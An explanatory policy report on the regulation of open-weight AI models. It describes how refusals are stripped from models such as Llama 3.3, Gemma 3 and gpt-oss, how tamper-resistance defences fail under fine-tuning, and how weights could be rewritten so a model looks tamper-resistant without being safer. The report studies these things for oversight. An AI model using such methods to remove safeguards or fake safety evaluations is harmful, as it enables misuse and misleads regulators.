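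Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so at least one recipient probably does. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. She mentioned biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models as possible future risks, but said the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity.

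By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Both companies keep their leading models closed.

The clearest official work on open weights has been research rather than enforcement. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) is evaluating Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing several Chinese models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's, quotes Commission spokesman Maciej Berestecki as saying the JRC was comparing the models' capabilities, performance, limitations and risks. He did not say in the quoted remarks whether researchers were also testing versions without refusals.

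The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and did not negotiate special access with their developers. Because the weights of these models are already public, it could remove the refusals and measure the result without anyone's permission. The Commission has also asked the JRC and ENISA to build a joint platform for testing AI as part of its plan on AI and cybersecurity.

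## Do the reviews' assumptions fit the evidence of 2025 and 2026?

Removing an open-weight model's refusals now takes minutes and very little skill, so one assumption in the reviews is out of date. Governments also have little time to prepare, because recent estimates put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind closed ones, close to or below the shortest estimate the NTIA received in 2024. Filtering training data is the best hope for stronger safeguards, but a paper from October 2026 disputes how well it withstands fine-tuning. Few developers have published tests of what their models can do once the refusals are removed.

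### How much skill does removal take?

In May 2026, journalists at the Financial Times (FT) removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the FT story, adds that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit card details.

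The FT ran its tests with Alice, a company that tests models for AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The FT doesn't say whether experts checked the answers. The tests therefore show that altered models comply with harmful requests, but not that their advice would work.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that removing safeguards once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for an average person. WXXI News reports that Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, said the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone can now do it on a laptop costing about $400. A laptop at that price can run only fairly small models, so hardware still limits what people can do with the largest ones.

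The researchers who removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200 in 2023 had to know how to fine-tune a model. Software can now remove refusals for people who don't know how, so lack of skill is a weaker obstacle than Bengio and colleagues suggested in February 2026.

This also affects companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which lets them write their own scenarios for how a model could cause harm. In those scenarios, a company could no longer plausibly assume that trained refusals will stop a determined but unskilled person from misusing its model.

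### Counting altered models

In 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that these models outnumber those altered by other methods.

The developer of one removal program told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is true, officials should assume that someone will remove a new open-weight model's safeguards within hours of its release.

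The two counts of models probably overlap, so they can't be added together. The FT gives no independent check of the download figure, and one person may download many models or the same model several times. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, so 13 million is about four months of downloads for that one model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025. The 6,000 altered models would be about 0.3 per cent of that total.

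These figures show how available altered models are, but not how much harm they cause. Evidence of harm from altered language models is mostly anecdotal. For instance, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended software that removes safeguards to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case establishes that a model helped someone commit a crime.

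Altered models also have legitimate uses. Police can simulate terrorist attacks with them, and security researchers can study attacks that an ordinary model would refuse to discuss. Because people run the models privately, nobody knows how common each kind of use is. Investigators have already documented the use of image generators to make images of child sexual abuse, but for language models, the NTIA's question about how much open weights add to the harm remains largely unanswered.

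### Defences added after training

The NTIA thought weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release "may work". Most attempts since have modified a model after its main training, and outside teams have defeated even the best of them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Two papers from May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and *A Few Steps Further*, report that defences against fine-tuning fail under simple attacks or weaken as fine-tuning continues.

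Defences are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) is a set of standard tests meant to fix this. Its developers have run it on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack. Most research also concentrates on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that people can weaken a model's safety in other ways, such as compressing the model or merging it with another, and that researchers haven't yet tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes.

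### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To test filtering, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some models. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 9 per cent of the total. A second version also used a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to put harmless documents back. This version used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

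The team measured the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

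The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still did poorly on the questions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training, and their unrelated abilities did not decline. This may explain the "10 times" figure in the International AI Safety Report.

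Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material.

However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If renting a chip costs about $3 an hour, each attack cost roughly $100. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but not how a filtered model would fare against someone who spent $10,000 or had better data.

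Circuit breaking made it harder for filtered models to use dangerous information that someone gave them, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a text containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little if the attacker could have found and read the text without it.

Ethayarajh also cautions that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious requests. This is mainly a problem for closed models, because recognising a malicious request only helps a model refuse it, and an attacker can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

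OpenAI had less success with filtering. Before training gpt-oss, the company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related datasets. Yet it found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which it had not halved the data. Half of a very large dataset may still be enough to learn from. Regulators therefore need to know how much material a developer removed, and Casper and colleagues found that developers often do not report this.

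### The dispute over filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model can lack dangerous information and still learn it quickly. They measure information with a standard quantity called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. Mutual information is zero if knowing X doesn't help you predict Y. For example, if a filter removes every document in a randomly drawn set, the model's weights contain no information about which documents were in that set.

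Rosati and colleagues use a tiny model to show that this doesn't guarantee slow learning. Suppose the input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is always X, and the model has one weight, a, and answers aX. With a = 0, it always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the correct ones. Its error is:

½(a − 1)²

The model has no information when it is released, with a = 0. Fine-tuning changes a in the direction that reduces the error. The slope of the error at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

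Large models are far more complicated, but here too the arrangement of the weights affects how fast a model learns. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues took O'Brien's strictly filtered model and an unfiltered one, and rewrote the weights of each without changing its answers. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on the biology questions, keeping some questions back for testing. These are the average scores over three runs, in per cent:

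| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Questions kept back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers allow for this kind of rewriting.

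That goes somewhat further than their results. On the held-out questions, which better test what a model has learned, the filtered model was still six points behind. With only three runs, either a difference or the lack of one could be due to chance. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien's and used different training material, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues say more cautiously that their results limit what anyone can certify about a filtered model, and that filtering may still be useful.

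The result for the slowed-down unfiltered model is perhaps the more important one for regulators. The model reached 60 per cent on the fine-tuning questions after 225 steps instead of 125, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. A developer could therefore make a model look tamper-resistant without making it safer. The EU's Code calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against fine-tuning. If a company cites a number of steps as evidence of this, the AI Office should also ask whether the testers tried to speed up the attack.

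### How far behind are open-weight models?

The NTIA's plan relied on its policymaking runway, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the lag doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily.

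In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3.

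| Source | Date | Subject | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Policy | Early 2024 | General ability | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI | Early 2024 | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The table can't show exactly how much the gap has changed because the 2024 figures are commenters' estimates, not measurements made by the same method as the recent figures. The recent figures also depend on which tests are used. CAISI, for example, estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, four times DeepSeek's own estimate.

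Even with an eight-month gap, people could probably download an open-weight model with a dangerous new ability before officials finished a review as long as the NTIA's. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the smaller gap in cybersecurity gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

So far, the NTIA has been right that closed models would reach new capabilities first. AISI has found closed models ahead in cybersecurity since it began tracking this in 2023. Officials can therefore still get a short warning about open models from tests of closed ones.

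### Do developers test altered versions?

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues published a review of developers' documentation. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and looked at each one's most downloaded model family. The ten included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.ai. Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss. Six organisations mentioned selecting safer training data, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages.

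The team also checked six image and video generators, including several that people commonly use to make deepfakes. None of their developers reported a tampering evaluation either.

The sample dates from October 2025, so it doesn't include GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or other models from 2026. Its models were also selected by popularity, and some of the most downloaded models are small and not especially capable. Developers may have run tests without publishing them. Google told the FT that its open models go through "rigorous internal safety evaluations", and a person close to Meta said the company assesses its models' capabilities before release. In the statements the FT reported, neither Google nor the person close to Meta said whether the companies tested versions without refusals.

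The International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code call for tests that go beyond the model as released. Published evidence suggests that such tests were not yet normal practice in 2025.

### What OpenAI learned from gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show why developers should test altered versions of their models. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make. OpenAI therefore assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This attacker is far better funded than the one in O'Brien's experiment.

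OpenAI's researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals. Afterwards it refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on a test of scientific knowledge. They then did the malicious fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity.

One biology test consisted of open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. A company that tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing from this test about what people could soon do with the model.

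The altered model did less well on other tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach the company's "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

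Some of the improvement in biology came from new abilities, including better use of web searches. The rest came at least partly from removing refusals, which let people use knowledge the model already had. That part of the improvement supports the argument that removing safeguards adds no ability, but it also shows why the argument is only limited reassurance when the model knows a lot.

Removing refusals made no difference in the cybersecurity tests because gpt-oss had never refused them. Extra training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The model often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon.

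OpenAI acknowledged that it might have underestimated what an attacker could do. Its training data was fairly small, and it didn't put back the biological material it had filtered out. It also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them too and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, since other open-weight models already did about as well on most biology tests. But it warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases can add up. It expected that even small open-weight models might reach its "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

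### Closed models and displaced risk

Gomes argues that restricting open weights would not address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. The NTIA gave a cost of up to $200 for an open-weight model. The two figures come from experiments with different models and methods, but they don't suggest that fine-tuning away a model's refusals is always cheaper when the weights are public.

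Open-weight and closed models differ more after they have been altered, because only a closed model's provider can withdraw the altered version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that a developer's tests of an open-weight model reveal little about altered versions, which nobody has to test before people use them.

Gomes also warns that restrictions could push people towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and other channels that nobody monitors. As evidence, he cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite US export controls, and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. Both suggest that people evade controls, but neither shows what would happen if a government restricted the publication of weights. People who run altered models on their own machines are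 already unmonitored, so a restriction could hardly make their activity less visible.
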